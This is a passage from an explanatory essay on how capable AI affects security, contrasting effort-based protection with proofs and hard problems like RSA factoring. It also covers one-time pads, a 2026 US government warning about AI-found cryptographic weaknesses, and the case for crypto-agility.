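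If a program is proven to be free of a class of flaws, such as memory-safety errors, attackers can't find any to exploit. This is the best reason to expect defenders to gain in the long run, because one proof rules out every flaw in that class, while attackers must find flaws individually. But many devices will keep running old software for decades, and stolen passwords and bribed employees will work just as well against verified programs.

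### Protection by proof, by effort and by hardness

Capable AI most directly threatens security that depends only on how much effort an attack takes, as many everyday protections do. For example, an office may have a server that nobody has updated since 2015, which has been safe because no criminal thought breaking in was worth a week's work. Once an AI agent can do that work overnight for a few dollars, the server has no protection left.

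Intelligence alone doesn't make every attack easier. A random 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. If guessing the key is the only way to break the encryption, a smarter attacker can't guess any better. However, for almost every encryption method in use, nobody has proved that guessing is the only way.

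RSA, one of the most widely used cryptographic methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering the two numbers that someone has multiplied together. Recovering 83 and 97 from 8,051 is manageable, but RSA typically uses numbers with more than 600 digits. No publicly known method can factor these on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, though a mathematician or an AI could still discover a faster one.

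The one-time pad, a method of encryption, needs no such assumption. To encrypt a digit, the sender adds a random secret digit and transmits only the last digit of the sum. If the message digit is 7 and the secret digit is 5, the sum is 12 and the sender transmits 2. Someone who intercepts the 2 learns nothing about the message, because any message digit could have produced it. For example, a message digit of 4 with a secret digit of 8 also gives 2. No amount of intelligence or computing power would let an interceptor do better than guessing. But the secret key must be as long as the message and can be used only once, so the method is impractical for most purposes.

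Verified software often relies on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, too. A proof can show that a program follows the RSA standard exactly, but the program will still be insecure if someone finds a fast way to factor large numbers. The pharmacy's verified dispensing software also relies on such an assumption if it uses digital signatures to recognise a pharmacist's approval. An attacker who could forge a signature could get an order onto the approved list, and the software would dispense it without violating its policy.

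### Has AI weakened encryption in use?

Conventional information security has so far withstood more capable AI, by the US government's account. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use today. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that they didn't name the affected systems or explain what the companies had found. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA is "quite rare".

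Prince, whose company had received a briefing, went further and told people to assume that the discoveries affect any system that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, according to Torpey (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*. Some cryptographers replied that the danger may be overstated. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is "Vagueposting About the End of the Internet"*, points out that Cloudflare already offers newer encryption and that its share price rose 15% after the announcement. This financial interest is a reason to discount Prince's tone, but the agencies have no such interest. There is no public evidence that anyone can use the discoveries to read protected messages.

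The agencies want organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. These methods also rely on mathematical problems that nobody has proven to be hard, though the problems are different. Days before the government's announcement, Anthropic published weaknesses that its AI had found in encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the main post-quantum methods use lattices. The attacks cannot be carried out in practice, and Anthropic said they posed no real-world risk for now, but researchers expect them to improve.

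For this reason, Otto argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than trusting any particular one. Organisations can also combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. As with layered filters, this helps less if both fail together, and an AI good enough at mathematics to break one may also be able to break the other.

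Replacing an encryption algorithm doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. If a spy recorded an email encrypted with RSA in 2020, a fast method of factoring would let the spy read it, even if the sender had since switched to a stronger algorithm.
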